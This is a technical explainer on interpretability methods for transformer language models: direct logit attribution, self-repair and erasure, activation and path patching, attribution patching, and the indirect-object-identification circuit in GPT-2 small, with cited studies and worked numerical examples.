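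A ratio of 1 means that $a$ contains all of $b$, and a negative ratio means that $a$ points against it. On 300 samples of training text, they followed the output of L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, the first of the four layers). The ratio of the stream to this output rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and fell almost to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output.

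To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors that the six heads used to compute their values. This blocks V-composition without any other intervention in the run. After layer 2's attention, the residual stream contained 91% of L0H2's output, compared with 12% in a normal run. The erasing heads were therefore reading L0H2's output and adding a negative copy of it.

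The erasure has a large effect on DLA. For every position in 30 further samples, the researchers computed how much L0H2 added to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. They did the same for the part of the erasing heads' output that came from L0H2. The two amounts had a correlation of -0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of -0.61, so on average the erasing heads removed about 61% of the effect that DLA attributed to L0H2.

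Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They looked for tokens whose unembedding rows point in the direction L0H2 usually writes, and found " bottom", "State", " __" and " Church". For each token, they wrote a prompt that makes it the natural continuation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and DLA attributes a substantial share of this difference to L0H2. But when they replaced the head's input with its input from unrelated texts, its DLA for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. The other prompts gave the same result. For each prompt, they also replaced the inputs of the four other heads with the highest DLA, and those heads' DLA changed a lot.

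L0H2 therefore favours "bottom" whether or not the text is about cupboards. This test alone doesn't rule out a real but constant effect in favour of "bottom", which would act like a bias. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the erasure results show that most of what the head writes is gone after layer 2.

DLA's terms still sum to the logit in this model, with the erasing heads contributing negative terms. But it is a mistake to read a single term as a head's net contribution. If a later head removed 90% of what the small head writes, the small head's term would be +0.37 and the later head's would be -0.33. Removing the small head would eliminate both terms and change the logit difference by only 0.04.

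Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different right answers and combining it with activation patching. Patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run and lets later components respond. Averaging works well for L0H2 because that head pushes towards "bottom" even when "bottom" is wrong. It wouldn't reveal a head that writes the right answer on every prompt if later components erase most of that output each time. The counterexample comes from one head in one small model, so it proves that DLA can fail this way but gives little evidence of how often it does.

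### When removing a head changes too little

McGrath and colleagues found a related discrepancy in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For every attention layer and MLP, they compared its DLA for the model's preferred answer with how much that answer's logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

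For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the DLA, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they may need. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly related. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's direct effect on the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLPs lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the removal.

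These two responses can look identical in an ablation experiment. Suppose the small head adds 0.37 to a logit difference and one later component reacts to it.

| | Head | Later component | Sum | Later component without the head | Sum without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete erasure | 0.37 | -0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete self-repair | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In both rows, the head's DLA is 0.37 and removing the head leaves the sum unchanged. Under erasure, the head makes no net contribution to the prediction, while under self-repair it does contribute, and the later component can replace that contribution when the head is removed. Measuring the later component's DLA before and after the removal distinguishes the two cases.

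McGrath and colleagues measured the size of the response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and comparing the total with the direct effect of the removed attention layer. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. When earlier layers were removed, later attention layers did much of the compensating, but at layer 23 the compensation came almost entirely from MLPs that erased less. The earliest layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so DLA captures very little of what they do.

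Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads on ordinary training text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. For Pythia-1B, an openly available model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

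Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes removing a head that had supported the right answer raised that answer's logit. Some heads in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of removing them.

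DLA still has some value for finding important heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that components differ so much in importance that a head usually stays above the threshold for inclusion in a circuit even if self-repair hides much of its effect. This is less reliable for heads near the threshold, because self-repair may hide one and not another.

### Part of the repair comes from the normalisation

Self-repair appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the final normalisation is the only component after the last layer's heads. DLA holds the normalisation's scale fixed, but the model recomputes that scale when a head is removed.

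If the scale is $s$ before the removal and $s'$ after it, and no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\, \Delta \mathrm{DE} ,$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Removing a head that promotes the correct token tends to shorten the stream, because other components promote that token too and their vectors partly align with the head's. The smaller scale then amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $s/s'$ is 1.02. The existing logit gains 0.24 and the loss of the head costs 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27, only about half of what DLA predicts.

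The same formula holds for logit differences, which are usually much smaller than the logit of a confident prediction. With a difference of 3.56, amplification contributes only 0.07 and the fall is 0.44. This is another reason to prefer differences, although amplification still affects the result.

In a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output from another text. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's average output and on all of them when they used zero. Across models, the normalisation restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The researchers capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging and treat the result as a rough indication. (They also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, because self-repair restores only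 part of the direct effect.)

Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that offset the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both changes, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active such neuron, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. The neurons responsible varied by prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

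### Why would a model repair itself?

A language model in normal use never loses a head, so the ability to compensate for one seems to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues saw backup heads take over in GPT-2 small and suggested that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would therefore favour redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still strengthen the effect in models that use it. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component by accident and so favours networks that can compensate, but their experiments don't test this.

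Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can correct the same error, and once one has done so, the others don't need to. If the first head is missing, the error is still there when the stream reaches the next one. As evidence, they multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the head's own input. The head then contributed less, as one would expect if its output also signals that the error has been corrected.

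The evidence is mixed, however, since other heads contributed more in the same experiment. Rushing and Nanda also observed that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, though they didn't test this systematically. The hypothesis may therefore fit heads that several layers can substitute for, but not heads with a specialised role in a longer circuit.

Some self-repair may be a by-product of the experiments. Removing a head can produce internal states that no text would produce, and the model was not trained to handle them. The normalisation effect is an example, since it results from dividing by a shorter vector and requires no backup mechanism. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing the head's output with zero, since that changes the stream's length most, or freezing the normalisation during the experiment. But normalisation accounts for only part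 of self-repair, and changes in later heads and MLPs remain.

### Corrections in an ordinary run

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that later layers also oppose earlier ones when nothing has been removed from the model. The paper combines each layer's attention and MLP outputs into one vector and compares these vectors between layers, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with cosines that averaged about -0.2 and went as low as -0.4. Layers further apart wrote mostly unrelated or mutually reinforcing vectors.

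A cosine of -0.2 indicates much weaker opposition than the erasure in GELU-4L. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, the projection ratio is also -0.2, so the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair.

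The second layer corrects the first layer's output in some directions but not others. The researchers approximated the second layer's response by a matrix and looked at its eigenvalues along the 50 strongest directions of the first layer's output. Many were near -1, so the second layer cancels whatever the first adds in those directions. Others were near 0.5, so the second layer adds half as much again. But these 50 directions make up only a little over 15% of the variance in the first layer's output, so the finding doesn't describe most of that output.

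Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, DLA would count a head as promoting words that the next layer removes.

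How much this affects DLA in practice is uncertain, because the study compares whole layers and doesn't measure logits. The corrections are strongest in the first two thirds of a model, and researchers mostly use DLA to study heads near the end. MLPs seem to make most of the corrections, and they oppose both the preceding attention layer and the preceding MLP. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, but its models still show self-repair, so opposition between adjacent layers can't be the only cause of self-repair. DLA's record on GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to its reliability in Llama or Gemma, where the next layer is more likely to correct a head's output.

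## Through which later components does a head act?

The third coordinate of the small head's output has no direct effect on either name's logit, but a later head could read it. Suppose a later head at the final "to" attends only to the two names. Its attention score is 5 times the third coordinate for "Mary" and 0 for "John", and it adds 3 times its attention weight on each name to that name's logit. If the coordinate is 0.4, the scores are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the later head adds 2.28 to the logit difference. If the coordinate is 0, the later head attends to both names equally and adds nothing to the difference.

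The small head's direct effect on the logit difference is 0.37, so its influence through the later head's query is about six times as large. DLA misses this influence because it assigns the whole 2.28 to the later head.

A head's total effect includes both its direct effect and its indirect effect through later components. In this example, removing the small head's output causes a direct drop of 0.37 and an indirect drop of 2.28, for a total of 2.65. The two parts add up exactly because the logits are the sum of the two heads' outputs. In a real model they may not, because later heads, MLPs and the final normalisation can combine them nonlinearly.

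### Patching a component

Activation patching measures a total effect by copying an activation from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it with three runs. We save the model's activations on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, we repeat the corrupted prompt but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching isolates this information better than ablation because the two prompts share almost everything else. Setting an activation to zero also removes the information that the text is English and that a place name should follow.

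Overwriting a head's output affects every later component that reads it, so we can't tell from activation patching alone which of them mattered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two cases that activation patching can't distinguish. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A and strengthens or weakens its effect. Patching A or B changes the output in both cases.

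### Patching a path

Path patching isolates a route from a sending component to a receiving one. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads. The sender is one head, and the receiver can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream. The procedure has four stages:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a counterfactual text, and record every head's output in both runs.
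2. Run the original text again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisations recompute theirs.
3. During this run, save what reaches the receiver, for example the query that a later head would compute from the altered stream.
4. Run the original text one last time, overwriting only the receiver's input with the saved value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

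Holding the other heads fixed in the second stage blocks every route to the receiver that passes through another head. The last run then measures how the change at the receiver affects the prediction.

The counterfactual text here is one on which the small head writes nothing. The head's output can be patched along two routes, one to the logits and one to the later head's query. Patching both at once has the same effect as activation patching.

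| Route patched | Later head's attention to Mary and John | Added by small head | Added by later head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.37 | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| To the logits | 0.88, 0.12 | 0 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| To the later head's query | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can also split the effect by source token if we keep the small head's attention weights fixed. The third coordinate comes entirely from John. Removing John's term would eliminate the later head's contribution of 2.28, but also the 0.10 that John contributes directly against the right answer, so the logit difference would fall by 2.18. Removing Mary's term would lower it by only 0.40. John has the smallest attention weight and the worst direct effect, but by far the largest total effect.

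### What counts as direct

Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs when they measure what they call a head's direct effect on the final residual stream. Their measure therefore includes routes from the head through one or more MLPs to the logits, which DLA leaves out. Suppose an MLP after the small head responds to its output by lowering the logit of "Mary" by 0.10. DLA still gives the head 0.37, while path patching to the final stream gives 0.27. Both numbers are correct, and they can differ even when no other head is involved.

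The two methods also use different baselines. DLA in effect compares the head's output with zero, while path patching compares it with the head's output on the counterfactual text. Path patching therefore leaves out constant effects, like L0H2's push towards "bottom" on almost any text. This is usually what we want when asking how a model uses a particular piece of information, but it is a disadvantage when we are studying the constant effect itself.

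"Path patching" can refer to different procedures. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) corrupts a sending head, records the resulting activation of a later head, and inserts only that activation into a clean run. As described, the procedure doesn't freeze the heads between the two. Its score for a pair of heads can therefore include influence that travels through a third head, so a high score doesn't establish a direct connection.

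### Testing a set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find connections one receiver at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) turned it into a test of a complete hypothesis about which paths from input to output are important, with any number of paths allowed. The model receives the original input along those paths and a counterfactual input along all others. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change.

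A small network with two layers shows how one model can take two inputs at once. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the network computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. To test the claim that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ writes, keep the original input $x_r$ everywhere except on the path from $f_0$ to $f_1$, which gets the counterfactual input $x_c$:

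$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_r) + x_r .$$

Replacing the output of $f_0$ everywhere would also have changed the second term, so no intervention on whole components can test this claim. The drawback of intervening on paths instead is that their number grows exponentially with depth.

For a measure of difference $\delta$, such as the absolute change in the loss, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by the proportion it explains:

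$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\right]} .$$

A score of 100% means the other paths make no difference. The score can be negative if a hypothesis does worse than the hypothesis that no path matters.

They applied this to the standard account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head supplies the key and the embeddings supply the query and value. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs, and the test text was the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web documents. The standard account scored only 28.2%, on a scale where 0% meant that a hypothesis did no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant.

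The missing paths were mostly easy to understand. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, so the induction heads could read that token through them as well as from the embedding. Adding these routes for the queries and values, and similar routes from the previous token for the keys, raised the score to 48.6%. Some first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens, which allows a match on more than one word. Including a window of three tokens raised the score to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also seemed to repeat earlier words that were likely to recur, whether or not the preceding word matched. Adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

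This doesn't contradict the weight analysis of Elhage and colleagues, who showed that induction heads can work in the simple way. But a correct mechanism can leave out much of what a head does. On ordinary text, these two heads used more information than the mechanism requires, and one of them apparently had a second function.

### Which counterfactual?

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between two inputs, so the choice of counterfactual determines which components it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or indicate that the answer is a country, because both prompts require the same response from them.

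In sentences about Mary and John, replacing one name traces where the model represents that name. Swapping the two names in the first clause, while keeping the same giver, traces where it represents position. Replacing all the names with new ones changes both name and position and finds more components, but makes it harder to tell what each one does. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a proposed circuit.

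Random noise is a much less precise counterfactual than activations from another prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, often a round one. For each of the 144 heads, they replaced the activations along paths through that head with those from a prompt containing a different number. They compared this path patching with adding noise to the number's embedding and with setting the head's output to zero. Path patching picked out fewer heads than noise did.

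Heads 5.6 (head 6 in layer 5, counting from zero) and 6.1 show where some of the extra heads may come from. The table gives the probability that GPT-2 small continues with any number, which is 88.1% without intervention.

| Heads changed | Input corrupted with noise | Input from another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that a number precedes the hyphen. Noise destroys this information, but substituting another number preserves it. If so, the noise experiment correctly shows that the heads matter, and path patching correctly shows that they do little to convey which number it is. The evidence fits this explanation, but the researchers had no independent record of the true mechanism.

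Noise can also put a model into states it never normally reaches. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name and patched one head at a time, averaging over 500 prompts. Head 0.10 normally attends from that occurrence to the earlier one, which helps the model detect the repetition. Noise largely removed this attention, and patching made the head appear harmful. This didn't happen when they substituted another name instead of adding noise.

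The difference also appears in MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing one landmark with another. In some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper result. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens with similar ones, but they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

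### Which metric?

Zhang and Nanda also compared ways of scoring the output. The probability of the right answer can't fall below zero, so it can hide heads that work against that answer. If only two names are possible and the corrupted prompt leaves the logit difference at -4, the right name has a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a helpful head that adds 4 to the logit difference raises this probability to 50%. Restoring a harmful head that subtracts 4 lowers it by less than 1.8 percentage points, although the effect on the logits is just as large. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the circuit's two harmful heads using probability and both using the logit difference.

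The logit difference is usually normalised so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

Kullback-Leibler divergence instead compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it also responds to changes in tokens other than the two answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it for the number prompts, where many continuations are acceptable.

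The answer used to score an intervention can matter as much as the scoring formula. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) traces how models keep track of objects when a text describes a situation and then changes it. It uses path patching to identify four groups of heads one after another. It scores each intervention by either the object from the original description or the object from a later "put" operation, because the two scores favour heads that support different answers.

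Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out. If patching a path raises the logit difference by 1 on half the texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average change is zero and the path appears unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that this can happen with the score Wang and colleagues used to validate their circuit. Averaging the absolute change avoids the problem. But cancellation can be useful. In a set of questions that ask equally often for the bigger and the smaller of two animals, a general preference for common words should cancel out, leaving the effects of the parts of the model that use facts about the animals.

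### Patching in or patching out?

Denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to bring back the behaviour, while noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaced. The two can give very different results for the same head.

Suppose two earlier heads each write 0.4 into the third coordinate that the later head reads. The coordinate is then 0.8, and the later head adds 2.89 to the logit difference. If we corrupt one earlier head, the coordinate falls to 0.4 and the contribution to 2.28, a loss of 0.61. If we instead corrupt both and restore one, the contribution rises from 0 to 2.28. The same head accounts for 21% of the effect in the first experiment and 79% in the second because the softmax is already close to its limit when both heads are active.

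Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme version as an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough. Noising one of them has no effect, so denoising is the better way to find both. An AND gate needs both components, so denoising one has no effect and noising is the better way to find both. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its restored activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

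Self-repair can act like an OR gate, since a later head may take over when we corrupt an earlier one. Redundancy also limits what we can learn from a set of paths. If five identical components decide by majority, any three of them are sufficient, and a hypothesis that lists only those three explains 100% of the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a test of sufficiency, not completeness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference from "patching this component changes the behaviour" to "this component is the mechanism", because other routes might have had the same effect. It recommends testing in both directions as a practical way to narrow this gap.

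### Cost and gradient approximations

Testing every route takes a lot of computation even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and a sender can reach a receiver through its query, key or value. With 200 pairs of texts for each test, the last stage alone would take about 5.7 million runs. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They tested which heads affect the final stream, made the important ones the next receivers, and repeated the search. Each round tests at most 144 senders. The search can miss a head whose effect is spread over many receivers, because those receivers may all be too weak to qualify for the next round.

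Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation, replaces the separate runs with a gradient. If a component's activation is $a$ in one run and $\tilde a$ in the other, and $m$ is the metric, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$(\tilde a - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} .$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The estimate is exact if the metric is a linear function of the activation. The softmax makes the metric nonlinear, and the later head shows how large the error can be. If the third coordinate is $c$, this head adds $3 \tanh(5c/2)$ to the logit difference. The table shows this contribution at two values of $c$, and the gradient estimate of how much of it would be lost if $c$ became 0.

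| Third coordinate | True contribution | Estimate, gradient from original run | Estimate, gradient from run with $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.28 | 1.26 | 3.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.99 | 0.09 | 9.00 |

At 1.2, the later head already puts almost all its attention on "Mary", so a small change in the coordinate hardly affects that attention. The gradient from the original run therefore misses nearly the whole effect, just as gradients can miss the first "Mary" in an induction head's computation. The gradient at zero overestimates the effect because it extends the steepest slope of the curve far beyond the range where that slope applies.

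For routes through queries and keys, one remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. This gives the right answer in the example because the later head's contribution is linear in its attention weights. Gradients can also produce a shortlist of heads for real patching, but that corrects only overestimates, because a head with an estimate near zero never reaches the shortlist.

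### When the attention pattern and the causal effect disagree

Attention patterns take much less compute to collect than patching results, so it would be useful if they identified the same heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two explanations of how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. One is that models use induction heads, and the other is that they use function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, such as translating a word or giving its opposite.

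Yin and Steinhardt scored the two kinds of head differently. A head's induction score is its average attention to the token an induction head should copy, measured on repeated random sequences, so it depends only on the attention pattern. The function-vector score comes from activation patching. They gave the model a prompt containing ten examples with their answers shuffled, which hides the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

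In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

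This relation had made induction heads appear more important than they were. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then removed induction heads but kept any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The test tasks were separate from those used to compute the function-vector scores, so the result isn't just a repeat of the same measurement.

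However, the ranking depended on the metric. Olsson and colleagues had measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. The attention pattern of induction heads therefore pointed to a real function, but not the one that determines accuracy on new tasks.

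The study doesn't isolate the difference between attention patterns and causal effects, because its two scores also measure different functions on different texts. A causal score for copying repeated tokens might have agreed closely with the induction score. But the results do show that we can't choose heads by a recognisable attention pattern and assume that they cause a broader ability. During training, many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and later lost much of that pattern, which can make the two types of head easy to confuse.

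### Uses in 2026

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches queries and values separately to find how models update which object belongs to which entity. Keeping 38 of the 672 attention heads and replacing the outputs of the rest with averages gave an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and an average of 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. This shows that the selected heads are largely sufficient for the task, but not that every one is necessary. One group of heads contributed in some models but was not in the final circuit of another, so the routes may not carry over between models.

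In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to choose which quarter of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B should keep full attention, with linear attention replacing it in the rest. Linear attention takes less compute on long texts but is worse at retrieving exact details. To rank the heads, they patched each one with later attention frozen, then used path patching to find earlier heads that acted through the important ones. For retrieval, this search needed only about two rounds. They combined the ranking with a similar one for general ability.

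Only 29 heads met the threshold for being critical to retrieval, even though corrupting a head had to remove just 1% of the normalised logit difference. Removing the top few heads still made retrieval collapse, whereas removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. The table gives the rebuilt models' accuracy at finding a single item in a long text.

| How heads were chosen for full attention | 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |
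|---|---|---|
| Same fraction in every layer, fixed positions | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Best-ranked in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| Best-ranked across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

The ranking was useful for more than describing the original model. But none of these alternatives ranks heads by attention weight or DLA, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain required patching.

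Random heads are an important control because patching almost any component can have some effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies cases in which a hint in the prompt makes a model switch its answer. Some heads, called readers, attend to the hinted answer, and later heads, called writers, pass the effect on. Restoring three early readers to their outputs from a prompt without the hint reversed 17 of 76 switches. Restoring three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10, but only 3 when the writers were frozen. The writers therefore pass on the effects of other heads, not only those of the readers.

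*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a control for the content of the patch. It patches in activations either from a matched prompt or from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. If both restore the answer, the effect must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

Patching can also separate the two circuits inside one head. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, changes what a head attends to while keeping its values and all other heads fixed. It tests this on all 1,152 heads with one set of examples, uses a second set to choose how many heads to patch together, and tests the chosen heads once on a third. A search over so many heads will find some large effects by chance. The held-out examples and a comparison with an equal number of random heads guard against mistaking those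 effects for a mechanism.

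## What do these measures show together on one real circuit?

The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. The first clause names two people, the second names one of them again as the giver, and the model has to predict the other. In 2022 they wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They set out to explain this difference head by head, using most of the measures described so far. The model was already old and small, but researchers have returned to this circuit many times since.

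A simple procedure solves the task. It finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. To see which heads do something like this, Wang and colleagues made counterfactual prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer, but the grammar is the same and a name still fits next.

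For path patching, they took a head's output from one of these three-name sentences. For a knockout, they replaced the output with its average over such sentences from the same template. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, because every one of them repeats a name.

### Five heads that write a name

Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each head to the final residual stream at "to", and five heads stood out. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) greatly lowered the logit difference, so they support the right name. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they work against the right name.

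The three supporting heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues then compared each head's attention to a name with the projection of its output onto that name's unembedding row. Over 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81, so the attention weight is a good guide to what these heads write.

That correlation could still depend on something specific to these sentences. To test copying in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. These logits represent what the head would write if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name's logit is among the five highest. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them name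 mover heads.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to the names but write in the opposite direction. Their copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

Neither attention weights nor norms could have separated the two groups, because replacing $W_{OV}$ with $-W_{OV}$ leaves both unchanged ($\lVert -\alpha f \rVert = \lVert \alpha f \rVert$). In the small head, START, Mary and John would keep their weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and their norms of 0.07, 0.40 and 0.41, but the head's contribution to the logit difference would change from +0.37 to -0.37. Only measures that depend on the output's direction, such as DLA, path patching or the copy score, show this change.

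### Why the name movers look at Mary

The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so most of the task is getting them to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues therefore patched paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these four heads S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the second clause.

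These four heads favor the correct name mostly by changing where other heads attend, so the search for direct effects had not found them, and DLA would have missed their main function. Wang and colleagues measured this influence by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name occurs twice. Others swapped the two names in the first clause, which changed the position of the repeated name. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

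| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | -0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | -1.96 |
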